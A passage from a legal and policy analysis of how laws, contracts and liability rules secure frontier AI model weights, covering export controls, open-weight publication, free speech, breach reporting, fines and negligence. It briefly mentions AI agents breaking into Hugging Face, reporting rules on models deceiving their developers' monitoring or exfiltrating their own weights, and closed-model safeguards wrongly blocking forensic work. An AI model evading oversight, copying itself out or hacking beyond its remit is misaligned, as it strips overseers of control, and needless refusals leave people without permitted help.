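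Even a full export control on weights would only partly require developers to secure them. It would forbid a developer to transfer the weights to prohibited recipients, but if foreign hackers copied them, the hackers would be the exporters. To require developers to keep hackers out, the government has to attach security conditions to a licence, as it did in 2025, or use another kind of law.

### Selling AI to the Pentagon

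The government can also require security through its contracts. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI it acquires, expressly including model weights. The framework must address insiders, tampering, supply chain weaknesses, and theft or accidental exposure. It must also give priority to the most capable systems, which are the most likely targets.

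The act directly binds the Pentagon, and companies must provide the protections only when the department puts them into its procurement rules and contracts. The protections can then apply to companies that store or host the AI as well as those that develop it, a wider group than the state laws cover. But a developer that doesn't sell to the Pentagon has no duties under the act. Congress writes a new defence authorisation act nearly every year, so it could change these terms in the year-end 2026 bill. New procurement terms would still bind only companies that want the Pentagon's business.

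Older contract rules require defence contractors to protect sensitive government information on their own computers. A commercial model's weights usually belong to the developer and would not count as such information, though they might if the developer had trained the model further on sensitive military data.

Contracts give the government strong leverage over companies that depend on its business, but it can use that leverage for purposes other than security. On 27 February 2026 the president directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A court blocked parts of these measures a month later. If the government awards or withdraws contracts for reasons unrelated to a developer's security, the developer has less reason to spend money on meeting the security terms.

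### The June order and the September accord

The executive order of 2 June 2026, which set up voluntary testing of models before release, rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability.

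The order's security terms are mainly meant to protect developers from leaks on the government's side. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) lists protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These matter because weights shared with a tester could be stolen from the tester as well as from the developer. According to Mondaq, the order left the details, including safeguards for weights, to be worked out later.

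Participation may be less voluntary than the order suggests. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the framework as "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". The June letter to Anthropic, ten days after the order, makes that description plausible. OpenAI reportedly agreed that month to give the government approval rights over certain customers. Such pressure can change what a company does, but it doesn't create a security standard that anyone outside the negotiations can read or enforce.

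On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those controls could include weight security, and an auditor could examine it. But the Accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignored it would not break any law by doing so.

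### When a developer publishes its weights

A duty to keep weights secret makes no sense once the developer has published them. California's clause covers only "unreleased" weights, the EU Code's security commitment ends at publication, and the 2025 export rule exempted published weights. More generally, American export rules exclude published software and technology.

While 4E091 was in the regulations, a developer would have needed a licence to send its best model to one company in Shanghai, but not to post the same file online for every company in Shanghai to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, criticises the 2025 rule for leaving most open development outside the controls. Publication destroys the file's value as a secret, so few developers would publish a leading model just to avoid a licence. The gap matters more for developers whose business depends on giving weights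 away. Moonshot AI, for example, released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places that model within one generation of the American frontier.

### The case for restricting some releases

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that a mandatory safety review means little unless the government can stop the release of any model that fails, including one whose developer wants to publish the weights. Otherwise the law would require a developer to set up elaborate protection against theft of a dangerous model's weights, yet allow it to publish those same weights.

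A ban could work before a model's weights are published, because the developer still has the only copies. The usual objection, that a ban cannot work, is right about weights that are already public. The article quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. A restriction before publication would fail only when somebody else published an equally dangerous model. The best Chinese open-weight models have recently been about six to eight months behind the American frontier, so an American restriction might delay the release of such a model by roughly that long. This could be long enough to fix many software flaws, though probably not to prepare for a new biological weapon.

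Export controls could help buy time. Khawam (2026) writes in a September Lawfare article, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that they can still work "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate, since a government can count and inspect them. Controlling chips can slow a rival's next model, but it can't do much about model weights that people have already downloaded.

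In October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models that meet thresholds such as 10^26 training operations or two trillion parameters. Access through an API or a website would remain unrestricted, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. This is nearly the opposite of the June letter, which restricted access to a hosted model, and it makes more sense as a way to protect weights. Consultation closed on 15 November. The draft does not make clear how the controls would apply to weights that a developer posts for anyone to download.

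### The case for openness

Open weights are useful for defence as well as attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's investigators first tried advanced closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the forensic work as an attack and blocked it. The investigators completed the work with an open-weight model on their own machines, CBS News reports. A trusted-access scheme for security teams might solve this problem, but it would have to approve teams within hours, and a victim would still have to send sensitive evidence to an AI company.

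More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a broader version of this argument in a July letter. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged governments not to prohibit them. Small companies also have reasons to oppose a ban, since nearly half the founders in a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. The signatories' views should be discounted somewhat for commercial interest, since NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models. The same applies to closed developers such as Anthropic, which did not sign and would face less competition if governments restricted open models.

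Open weights also limit a government's ability to cut off access to a model. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* describes open models as a safeguard against official interference with access to information, and the events of June gave that concern some support. A hospital abroad that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight, but it would have kept any open-weight model it had already downloaded.

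The Atlantic Council wants regulators to focus on "conduct, not code", which in practice means prosecuting people who misuse a model. That works well for fraud and ordinary hacking but badly for an attack that kills thousands of people, because punishment comes too late and may not deter the attacker. The best case for restricting publication therefore covers only models that tests show would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that are clearly more dangerous than anything already public. That test would probably still allow the publication of most open-weight models released so far.

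### Whether weights are speech

An American ban on publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The closest precedent is the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission under its export rules. As a Lawfare essay recounts, a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 that the export licensing system was unconstitutional, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules.

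On one view, treating source code as speech gives little support for treating weights the same way, because programmers write source code and other programmers read it. Nobody writes weights, and a person who looks at a trillion numbers learns almost nothing from them, so publishing weights is closer to distributing a machine. Another Lawfare essay takes the opposing view. It argues that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be treated as "pure speech", though it accepts that governments can still regulate AI systems.

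Whether model weights count as speech would affect what a government has to prove to ban their publication. If weights are pure speech, the ban would have to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. If they are mainly functional, the government would probably need only an important interest and a rule that restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass casualties would be a strong enough interest under either test. It would be harder to justify the scope of a law that covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. A ban based on what a model did in testing would be easier to defend.

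*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible advice for a legislature, which would otherwise risk losing the whole system in court after several years. The Supreme Court required such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It held that the censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and allow prompt review by a judge.

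A law on publishing weights could copy these rules. The agency might have 30 days to examine a model and would have to show a court why its release was too dangerous. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could publish. The June letter had none of these features. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called it a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

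The security duties themselves raise little free-speech concern. Requiring a developer to secure weights it wants to keep secret does not restrict its speech, and a thief has no constitutional right to publish weights stolen from its servers. The harder case is a third party who lawfully receives leaked weights and reposts them. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call that he had played no part in recording. That call concerned a public dispute, so a court might well treat model weights differently.

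## Reporting a breach, penalties and liability

A developer whose weights are stolen may have to notify the authorities, pay a fine, or compensate people harmed through use of the stolen copy. The American state laws require it to report a theft only if someone is hurt.

### What counts as a reportable incident

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

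- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

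According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One change limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

New York made a similar change. Its RAISE Act originally treated the theft, inadvertent release or "escape" of weights as a reportable incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to National Law Review. The Assembly version of the 2026 amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law*, replaced this with California's definition. The governor had signed the amendment by 27 March, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the final definition includes the injury condition. The engrossed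 Illinois text has the same condition.

With this condition, a report is likely to arrive too late to be much use. Authorities can do the most in the first days after a theft, when they can still warn likely targets or look for the thieves' servers. The developer may also never learn that someone was injured, or that its own model was involved.

The condition also weakens the emergency rule. All three state laws require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft that has not yet injured anyone is not normally a critical safety incident. Read literally, these laws would not require a developer to warn anybody even if it learned that thieves were about to use its model in an attack. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, and a court might interpret the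 wording broadly, but legislators should fix the wording.

There is a reasonable case for some reporting threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) has none for weights, so a developer would have to report an engineer who opened a weights file without permission but copied nothing. An agency that received many such reports might miss a serious one. New York's original test was a sensible compromise, because the theft of a leading model would nearly always meet it, while an engineer opening a file out of curiosity usually would not.

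A developer might have to report a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems even if nobody is hurt, because the states' rule on deception by a model does not require an injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, as far as is known, so OpenAI's duty to report it in California would have depended mainly on whether its agents had deceived OpenAI itself, and whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke deception.

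The EU Code is clearer. As Samwald and colleagues drafted it, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody has been hurt. Such breaches expressly include the exfiltration of weights by a person or by the model itself.

A company that has not signed the Code has more room to argue that it need not report a theft of model weights. Article 55 of the AI Act requires it to report "serious incidents". The Act's definition, quoted in draft guidance on a different group of AI systems (European Commission, 2025), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company could argue that a theft has not yet led to any of these, but the Commission might answer that the theft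 is itself serious harm to property.

### Deadlines and recipients

In California, a developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and the developer must tell both the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive these reports. Developers would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

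When the reporting period starts matters about as much as how long it lasts. In New York, Illinois and the federal bill, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's law refers to "discovering" the incident, which gives a developer more room to claim that its internal investigation isn't finished. Fireworks AI took about a month to revise its first account of its breach. A frontier developer in that position might have had reason to believe an incident had occurred well before it was ready to say it had discovered one.

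The EU Code requires companies to send a first report to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies outside the Code must report "without undue delay" under Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

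The deadline for reporting a theft of model weights is shorter than the deadline for reporting a death. Early warning may be worth more after a theft because the stolen copy is still a danger to other people.

The American reports can be short. A developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in a plain statement and says whether it involved internal use of the model. Signatories of the EU Code must also describe the chain of events, the root cause and their response. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies' lawyers slightly less reluctant to report.

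The public will probably learn little from the American reports. California, New York and Illinois all exempt them from public-records law, which makes sense while a developer is still fixing a flaw, and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. There are so few frontier developers that an agency may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep a summary anonymous. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* does not list one yet. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

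### A theft in which nobody is hurt

Suppose hackers working for a foreign government copy the weights of an American developer's newest model. The company is listed on a US exchange, sells the model in Europe through an API, and has signed the EU Code. The hackers take no customer data, and nobody has been hurt. On a Monday morning, the company first has good reason to believe the weights were stolen.

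| Rule | Must the company report? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | No | | |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | No | | |
| Illinois's SB 315 (start date unsettled) | No | | |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | It would have to | Under Secretary of Commerce | Thursday morning |
| EU Code (voluntary, but signed) | Yes | AI Office | Saturday |
| EU AI Act, if the company had not signed the Code | Arguable | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
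| US securities law | Yes, if the theft is material | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company decides that it is material |
| Contracts with customers and partners | Depends on the wording | The other party | Whatever the contract says |
| US defence contract rules | Only if the breach affected protected military information or the systems that hold it | The Pentagon | 72 hours after discovery |

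The AI Office in Brussels is the only regulator of AI models to which the company would clearly have to report this theft, and only because the company signed a voluntary code. None of the state AI laws requires the company to call the FBI, though a sensible company would do so within hours.

If thieves reached the weights through a European cloud host, the host might have its own duty to report the breach under the NIS2 directive. It would have to send its national authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

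Securities law requires a public company to report the theft of model weights in a filing only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, which is likely for a flagship model. The filing describes the effect on the company and can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The US Attorney General can delay the filing if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, which is quite plausible when the thief is a foreign government. A private company does not have to make such a filing, but like a public company, it must not mislead people who buy its shares. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for allegedly describing security failures as only a possibility when it already knew about one.

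Customer contracts usually require notice when an intruder reaches the customer's own data, so a developer that lost only its model weights might have no duty to tell its customers. A customer who had paid for a privately adapted version of the model would have a stronger claim to be told. If hackers stole the weights from a hosting provider, the developer would depend on its contract with that provider to learn of the theft.

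In the meantime, the company can stay silent, but under California's ban on false statements it would risk a penalty if it announced that its weights were safe. SB 53 protects staff whose work covers critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from their employer's activities. The bill once protected contractors too, but legislators removed that protection, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

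### Fines and who enforces them

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | $1 million per violation for each day it continues | US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in |
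| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

California's maximum fine was $10 million until legislators cut it. It is now at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, and serious security for weights costs far more than the fine. A lawsuit by the state would still be embarrassing, and customers might care more about the lawsuit than about the fine.

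The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations, which no court has yet had to decide. If a company promised to limit access to 50 employees and let in 300, a court might find one violation, with a fine of up to $1 million, or one for each of the 250 extra people, with fines of up to $250 million in total.

The federal bill would count each day of a violation separately, so a report filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. European fines could be much larger. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion, though the Commission would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

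The state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so. A start-up with no revenue could therefore ignore the reporting duty without risking a fine under these laws. The FRONTIER Act's penalty would apply to any frontier developer.

Nobody appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws for failing to secure weights or report their theft. The nearest thing to a test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disagreed and called the relevant wording ambiguous. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case. Promises about weight security could easily lead to similar disputes.

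### What a victim would have to prove

Fines go to the government, so anyone harmed through the use of a stolen model would have to sue for compensation. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no new right to sue, but they leave existing law in place. The New York State Assembly text also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, most obviously the thief, is responsible.

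Suppose a developer's employee sells a copy of the model weights to a criminal group. The group uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The criminals have disappeared, so her family sues the developer for negligence.

The family would first have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. American courts generally do not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but they make exceptions for those who create an unusual danger. California's courts have drawn this line with stolen vehicles. In 1954 the state's Supreme Court held that a driver who left her key in her car was not liable when a thief ran into someone. Ten years later it upheld a verdict against defendants who had left a two-ton truck overnight, with the key inside, in an area where theft was likely. A frontier model seems closer to the truck, because it is attractive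 to thieves and can do much more damage than most stolen property.

The family must next prove breach, meaning that the developer's security was unreasonably weak. That would be easier here than after an attack by a foreign intelligence service, because giving 300 people access when 50 would be enough is a fairly ordinary mistake. The developer's own framework could help the family. Courts often accept a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, though they don't usually treat them as decisive.

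Causation may be the hardest part to prove. The family would need to show that the criminals used this model and that the attack would probably have failed without it. Evidence of use may be hard to find, because criminals rarely keep records that would show it. The developer could also reply that a free open-weight model would have been enough, which might well be true for an ordinary attack on a hospital.

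The developer would also argue that the criminals' act broke the chain of responsibility. Courts reject this defence when the crime is exactly what the defendant should have guarded against. In 1983 New York's highest court upheld a verdict against a school system that had left chemicals unsecured. Two teenage employees had stolen some of the chemicals, and a younger child who found them was burned. But in 1998 a federal appeals court threw out a claim by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against companies that made the fertiliser in the bomb, because it considered the bomber's crime unforeseeable.

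A frontier developer would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable, because a family's lawyer could quote the company's own published framework on the danger in court.

Victims who lost only money would have a weaker case. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage. Claims by companies that lost sales because a stolen model disrupted a payment network could fail for the same reason.

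The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for some victims to claim compensation. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product will not have to prove carelessness, and a manufacturer will not be able to reduce its liability because a hacker exploited a flaw in the product. The directive will probably help less with stolen weights, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it did not place on the market, and the developer would argue that it never placed the stolen copy on the market.

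### Making the developer pay regardless of fault

The Future of Life Institute has drafted a model bill for state legislatures that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm caused by their frontier models, without proof of carelessness. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* treats developing, training and releasing these models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that traditionally includes blasting. Developers could not argue that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

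Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 people with substantial injuries or illness, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months. The family of the hospital patient could therefore use the law only if the attack counted as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue individually or as a class. The state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, but that cap would not apply to attacks on critical infrastructure.

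The draft does not mention stolen weights. Its main rule covers "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", which on its face includes harm caused by a stolen model. A developer could object that a theft is not a release, but the draft also lists development and training as dangerous activities. Alaska's Supreme Court applied strict liability after a theft in 1978, when it held companies that stored explosives liable for the damage after thieves blew up the store to hide what they had taken.

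Applied to stolen or copied models, the draft has some strange effects:

- A developer that publishes its weights is liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release. The draft sets no such limit for a stolen model, so a developer could face longer liability for losing weights than for giving them away.
- A cloud host is exempt if it is independent of the developer and did not shape the model. If thieves took the weights because of the host's carelessness, victims could use the new law only against the developer, though they could still sue the host for negligence.
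- The "chain of development" includes the developer of a model from which another was distilled. If a Chinese company secretly distilled Claude and its model caused a catastrophe, victims could try to sue Anthropic, which would have to argue that its contribution was too remote.

Legislators could correct all of these with a few sentences on stolen copies and unauthorised distillation.

The main argument for strict liability is that the developer profits from the model and is best placed to reduce the danger. The developer would have to pay even for a theft that no company could have prevented, as companies that store explosives do. An innocent victim has a better claim to be spared the loss than a developer who thinks it unfair to pay.

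A more serious objection is that even a very rich company might be unable to pay for the worst attacks. A developer that would go bankrupt at $100 billion in damages has little extra reason to prevent an attack costing $1 trillion. American law addresses this problem for nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, though it also caps their liability. The Future of Life Institute's draft has no insurance requirement, and adding one would make it much stronger. Insurers would probably inspect a developer's security before setting a price, which would provide some protection before a theft.

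Strict liability could also make developers less willing to admit that a model had been stolen, because an admission could help victims link the harm to the stolen model. The bill would work better alongside a firm duty to report thefts, with a larger penalty than the state laws now impose.

### Trade secrets and criminal law

Trade secret law gives developers a separate incentive to secure model weights, because a company that neglects "reasonable measures" to protect its secrets can lose its claim against a thief. Courts usually look for confidentiality agreements, passwords and limits on access, but they don't demand protection against every kind of spying. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that DuPont did not have to build a roof over an unfinished plant to stop a rival from photographing it from the air.

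A developer can therefore meet this standard with measures that would not stop a foreign intelligence service. If its model is stolen, the developer can recover its losses or the thief's profits, or up to three times that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. People harmed through use of the stolen model have no claim under this law.

Criminal law punishes the person who steals the weights. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison if done for commercial advantage, and up to 15 years if done to benefit a foreign government. An intruder may also have committed computer fraud. A developer that was merely careless with its own weights commits none of these offences.

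Prosecutors can charge an insider who steals AI trade secrets with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, as they did with the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material while he was building ties with technology companies in China. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, not a model's weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of each offence.

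Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them, but the jury was not persuaded. The verdict helps developers that want to see a dishonest employee convicted. It also suggests that a company can give many employees access to information without losing trade secret protection. Trade secret law therefore gives developers little reason to cut the number of people who can access the weights from, say, 300 to 50.

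The verdict came more than three and a half years after Ding began copying files. A criminal sentence may deter other employees, but it does not remove copies already abroad. Prosecutors also need the thief in custody. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them appears to have stood trial.
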